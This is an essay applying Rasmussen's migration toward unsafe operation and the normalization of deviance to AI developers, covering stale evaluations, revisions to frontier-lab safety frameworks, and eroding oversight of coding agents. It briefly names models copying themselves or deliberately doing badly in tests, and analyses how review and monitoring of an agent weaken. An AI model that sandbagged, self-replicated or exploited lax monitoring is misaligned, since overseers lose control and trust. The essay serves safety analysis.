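Rasmussen pictures daily work as movement within a space that has three boundaries. The company goes broke beyond the boundary of economic failure, the staff can't cope beyond the boundary of unacceptable workload, and a mistake may do irreversible harm beyond the boundary of acceptable performance. People have a lot of freedom inside the space because no instruction covers every detail of a job. This is why civil servants can disrupt an office without walking out by following the rules to the letter.

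Managers push for lower costs, which moves work away from economic failure, and staff look for easier methods, which moves it away from overload. Both pressures also move work toward the boundary of acceptable performance. Safety campaigns counter this, but Rasmussen thinks they work only while they continue, and the need to save money and effort is constant. Everyday practice therefore gradually moves toward the edge of safe operation, a process called migration.

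People seldom notice that they are approaching the boundary of safe operation, because hazardous systems usually have several layers of defence. When someone skips one, the others hold and nothing happens. Whether one person can safely skip a defence therefore depends on which ones people in other departments have already skipped.

Rasmussen's example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. The ship had become less stable because the shipyard had added heavy equipment, truck companies routinely overloaded their vehicles, and it sometimes carried too many passengers. The operations managers had also moved it to a harbour with a different kind of berth and were pressing the crew to work faster, which changed how the crew docked. Each group was saving money or effort in its own area, and none could easily see the combined effect. Rasmussen believes that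 if some extra precaution had prevented the final mistake in an accident like this, another mistake would very likely have caused one later. That is plausible but hard to test, because we can't observe what would have happened with the precaution in place.

### Twenty uneventful steps

Suppose a factory stores gas in a tank, and its safety margin is the gap between the usual pressure and the pressure at which the tank bursts. Each month somebody makes a small change that uses up 5 per cent of whatever margin is left, and nothing goes wrong. After *n* changes, the share of the original margin that remains is

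$$M_n = 0.95^n$$

| Changes so far | Margin left |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 20 | 36% |

A reviewer who compares each month's margin with the previous month's sees a 5 per cent loss every time, and so would never investigate under a rule that requires investigating any loss above 10 per cent. If the reviewer compared each month's margin with the original, the same rule would require an investigation after the third change, when the total loss reaches 14 per cent.

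The margin in this formula never reaches zero, so the changes alone don't burst the tank. But a very hot day that raises the pressure by 40 per cent of the original margin, which the tank would survive at first, would burst it after 18 changes. An investigator would find a hot day and a small change, both of which had happened at the factory before.

### The normalization of deviance

In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes how this happened at NASA before it lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Hot gas had been eroding the O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. The design did not allow for any erosion, but over several years engineers and managers came to treat it as an acceptable risk. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance.

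According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the engineers investigated and fixed each problem, for example by adding heat-resistant putty, and the shuttle kept returning from its flights. Each review used as its standard the damage that earlier reviews had accepted, like the factory reviewer who looks only at last month.

Vaughan explains why the warnings were hard to interpret. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage was followed by one with less or none, which suggested that the latest fix had worked. Some were weak, because they came from circumstances so unusual that engineers did not expect them to recur. Others became routine, and engineers took the repetition as a sign that the machine was behaving as predicted.

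The shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss before Challenger, which was much weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. If the chance of losing the shuttle had been 4 per cent on every flight, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been

$$0.96^{24} \approx 0.38$$

NASA also needed to keep to its schedule to secure funding from Congress. It held a formal review before each launch to challenge the engineers' judgements, but the reviewers depended on the same engineers for information. Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules* quotes Vaughan's view that the focus on rule violations after the disaster distracted people from this shared process, which had allowed NASA to "carry on as if nothing was wrong".

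After Challenger, NASA redid its failure mode and effects analysis, fixed what it could on its list of critical items, and began recording every anomaly. Foam still broke off and struck the shuttle during launches for years before NASA lost Columbia in 2003. At a press conference a few days after the accident, the programme manager still discounted foam as a probable cause, saying, "We were comfortable with it." The updated failure list had not stopped the migration toward the boundary of safe operation, but this was not a fair test of the list alone, because NASA never gave its new safety office the authority that the Challenger investigators had recommended, and budget pressure continued.

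### When the model or its use changes

A dangerous-capability list can go stale because the model changes, because people start using it differently, or because the company revises the list and its thresholds under pressure.

Models can now change a great deal between reviews. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and leading models scored under 1 per cent. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that by November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard version. If the rise were steady, it would be about ten points a month, and a developer that reviewed its models every six months could miss nearly 60 points. Real progress comes in jumps, however, and developers also test new models as they arrive. ARC-AGI-3 does not measure a dangerous ability, but it is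 a fair guide to how quickly an old result can become outdated.

Careful testing takes time, which makes this worse. Anthropic used to repeat its full evaluations every three months. In October 2024, after missing the deadline by three days, it extended the interval to six months so its testers would not have to rush. It has also supported a long laboratory trial on biological risks, and says that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

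Outside review adds further delay. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but METR published it on 5 November, 113 days later. On 10 November, Anthropic declared its research threshold met because of what it expected from future models. Zinner reports that Anthropic had published an assessment the day before that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible, and judging by the trend is a sensible way to deal with tests that lag behind.

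Changes in use can make an analysis obsolete even if the model stays the same. Suppose a company requires a person to approve every change its coding agent makes, and its reviewers have a total of 40 hours a week. If the agent makes 200 changes a week, they can spend 12 minutes on each. If engineers come to rely on the agent and its output grows to 800 changes, the reviewers have three minutes for each. The company is still following its rule, and retesting the model would not reveal the problem. OpenAI had a similar problem when people began asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice before the company had a test for flattery.

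### How OpenAI's framework has changed

Companies also change the lists. Under its first Preparedness Framework (2023), OpenAI rated models for several kinds of risk, including persuasion. Fortune reports that the company had said it would not release any model above "medium" risk. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), OpenAI's recent models had already reached "medium" for persuasion when the company dropped that category in April 2025. It also stopped distinguishing between low and medium risk.

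OpenAI's reason was that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. Some experts praised the new version for its clearer categories and its attention to newer dangers. The Decoder lists several that OpenAI now studies without set thresholds, such as models that copy themselves or deliberately do badly in tests. Critics objected that OpenAI left persuasion off even this second list. They accepted that society would have to deal with much of the problem but thought OpenAI should still track its own models.

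OpenAI removed a limit that might soon have cost it money, since one more step up in persuasion would have blocked a release under the old rule. The timing looks bad, but it does not prove a motive, because a company that had honestly decided the category was a mistake would have made the same change.

AINews also reports a provision under which OpenAI may adjust its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In Rasmussen's terms, a competitor that skips a costly safeguard moves the boundary of economic failure closer for everyone else.

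Legal requirements can also create pressure in the other direction. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate framework to meet Californian and European requirements, and it covers harmful manipulation, which overlaps with persuasion. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. Three months later, it announced that it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework.

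### How Anthropic's policy has changed

Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last five months of that period. The table shows some of the changes.

| Version | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full evaluations every six months instead of three | Looser |
| 2.2, May 2025 | The security standard no longer has to stop any sophisticated insider; before, it excluded only the most sophisticated ones working for a state | Looser |
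| 3.0, February 2026 | Separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry; requires regular risk reports | Looser commitments, more disclosure |
| 3.2, April 2026 | The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Tighter |
| 3.3, May 2026 | New wording for the threshold on novel chemical and biological weapons | Unclear |

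Version 3.0 made the largest change. GovAI explains that under the first version, Anthropic committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic still described version 2.2 as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Since version 3.0, it has promised to carry out its own plans but only aspires to follow the stricter recommendations.

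Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this "has not yet arisen". It also found its thresholds more ambiguous than it had expected, and thought that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. It could have defined the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but decided that this would go against the spirit of the policy and instead admitted that it could not keep its promise.

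A critic can reply that every developer could use the same argument. If each company lowers its requirements because another might, the whole industry could migrate toward the boundary without any company intending it. In its policy, Anthropic partly addresses this by committing to follow the stricter recommendations when it is confident that its competitors are doing so, but some company still has to adopt them first.

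Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November even though it had dropped the firm commitment. The company is also considering limits beyond its list. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that it wants to address how fast AI research proceeds as well as which models are too dangerous to release.

### Safeguards that weaken together

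Migration can also affect the safeguards that a list triggers. Carlucci and colleagues studied this with the functional resonance analysis method (FRAM), which analysts use to find hazards in systems where every control works. The analyst lists the activities that make up the work and how they depend on one another, then asks what would happen if several were at the lax end of their normal range at once. "Resonance" refers to the way small variations can reinforce one another.

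*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* applies the idea of migration toward the boundary of safe operation to a generic company's coding agent. The company's policies shape how engineers instruct the agent, what it may do, how people review its code and how the company monitors it. Over several months, staff grant exceptions to the permissions, remove monitoring rules that have never caught a real problem, and leave the review requirements unchanged while the workload grows. Each decision is reasonable, but they all respond to the same pressures and reduce the safety margin.

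In a hypothetical company with three independent safeguards that each miss 10 per cent of problems, one problem in 1,000 gets past all three. If each safeguard starts to miss 20 per cent, eight in 1,000 do. Each safeguard's team would report that its misses had doubled, but the company's risk would be eight times as high. The risk would be higher still if the safeguards had also started to miss the same problems.

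Replacing the model can suddenly leave a gap in monitoring, because the new model may behave differently while the monitoring is still tuned to the old one. The standard for judging the agent's work changes more slowly. As the agent writes more of the company's code, tests and documentation, people increasingly compare its new work with its own earlier work, and any consistent bias starts to look normal.

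These are possibilities, not observations. FRAM is meant for studying how people actually work, but Carlucci and colleagues again had only public documents. They discarded two candidate patterns, one because it was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed. Only the developers have the records that would show whether their safeguards are drifting.

### Hindsight and learning

Rasmussen's main examples of migration, including Bhopal, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl, are all accidents. Suppose 100 plants trim their safety margins and two explode. Investigators will find migration at both and may conclude that it leads to disaster, even though the other 98 plants did the same thing without exploding. To know how dangerous migration is, researchers would need to study those 98 as well.

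Columbia is somewhat better evidence, because the same pattern appeared seven years after Vaughan published her account of Challenger. But she also worked on the Columbia investigation, so the investigators were especially likely to notice the parallel. NASA also stopped flights to repair clearly dangerous faults, such as a cracked fuel duct. The problems it accepted were ambiguous, and they look obvious only in hindsight.

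Revising a standard can be a way of learning. In *A systems approach to risk management through leading safety indicators*, Leveson (2015) analysed NASA's safety management after Columbia and listed two opposite dangers. Outside pressure may weaken the standards, or the standards may stay the same while conditions change. Rasmussen notes that US regulators typically took six to ten years to write detailed rules, and by then the technology had changed. A developer still using its 2023 list of AI risks would also be relying on a document that was out of date.

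Evidence and timing help distinguish learning from migration. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that its research threshold was about the pace of AI progress, not the productivity of its researchers. That looks like learning, since readers had pointed out the ambiguity. Version 2.2 excluded more insiders, and that change is harder to judge. Anthropic called it minor, but made it in the same month that it first put the standard into effect.

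Judging each revision of Anthropic's policy separately repeats the factory reviewer's mistake. Compared with the first version, the current policy contains weaker promises about what the company will do and stronger ones about what it will disclose and who will check it. Whether this reduces safety overall depends on whether anyone acts on the disclosures.

### Watching the assumptions

Leveson's remedy is to monitor the assumptions that make a system safe. Her leading indicators are warning signs that an assumption has failed or is weakening. For example, before two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, air traffic safety there depended on the assumptions that two controllers would be on duty and that airlines trained pilots to obey the automatic collision warning if a controller contradicted it. The control centre had been leaving fewer than two controllers on duty at night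 for some time, and one airline had long neglected the training, but apparently nobody was responsible for checking.

Collecting more data does not make up for measuring the wrong things. NASA was gathering 600 safety measures a month just before it lost the space shuttle Columbia, and none of them helped predict the loss. Leveson says that chemical companies often count leaks, but that leak counts would not have revealed the growing risk before the major accidents of recent decades.

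For each indicator, Leveson would record the assumption, how and when to check it, and what to do if it fails. Two indicators for a capability list might look like this.

| | Indicator for the model | Indicator for its use |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | No model gains enough between full evaluations to pass a threshold unnoticed | Reviewers catch serious errors in the agent's code |
| How to check | Run a short, fixed set of hard tasks, some outside the listed areas, and compare the score with the one at the last full evaluation | Plant known errors in a sample of changes and count how many the reviewers catch |
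| When | For every new internal model, and monthly | Weekly, and whenever the agent's workload rises by a quarter |
| Action if it fails | Limit access to the model until testers repeat the full evaluation | Cut the number of changes the agent may submit until the catch rate recovers |

Both checks use a fixed reference point, so they reveal a large change even when it happens in small steps. The planted errors also measure what the company cares about, whereas a rule requiring approval for every change measures only whether someone approved it.

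Since nobody can monitor every assumption, Leveson would choose which to monitor by how severe the harm would be and whether the assumption could plausibly fail during the system's life, without estimating a probability. This keeps unlikely dangers from being ignored, but in a system that changes as fast as a language model, nearly every assumption could plausibly fail.

The indicators can migrate as well. Before the 1984 gas release at Bhopal, India, managers at the Union Carbide plant had turned off the refrigeration that kept a toxic chemical cool, probably to save money. Someone then raised the temperature at which the alarm would sound, which removed the early warning. An audit two years before the accident had found most of the practices that led to it, but the company never made sure anyone corrected them. A developer could likewise retire an indicator once it became inconvenient,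 so someone outside the team under pressure should have to approve any change.

### An STPA goes stale too

Leveson would use STPA to find the assumptions, but a control structure, like a fixed list, describes the system at one date. It becomes wrong when a company gives its agent a new tool, merges two safety teams or lets another AI do the reviewing. An analyst can also record only the assumptions that somebody has noticed. Shell kept relying on an old test after changing its catalyst because its staff did not think of the liquid's harmlessness as an assumption.

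STPA is easier to update than a capability list because losses and hazards change slowly. After an upgrade, the team can usually keep those and recheck only the control loops that involve the model. Leveson also recommends "signposts", expected changes that trigger a review of the analysis, and a developer could treat every new model as one. If a full analysis took three weeks and new models arrived every two months, a team that started again each time would spend about a third of the year on it. A company in a hurry would be tempted to skip a round, especially if the previous few had found nothing.
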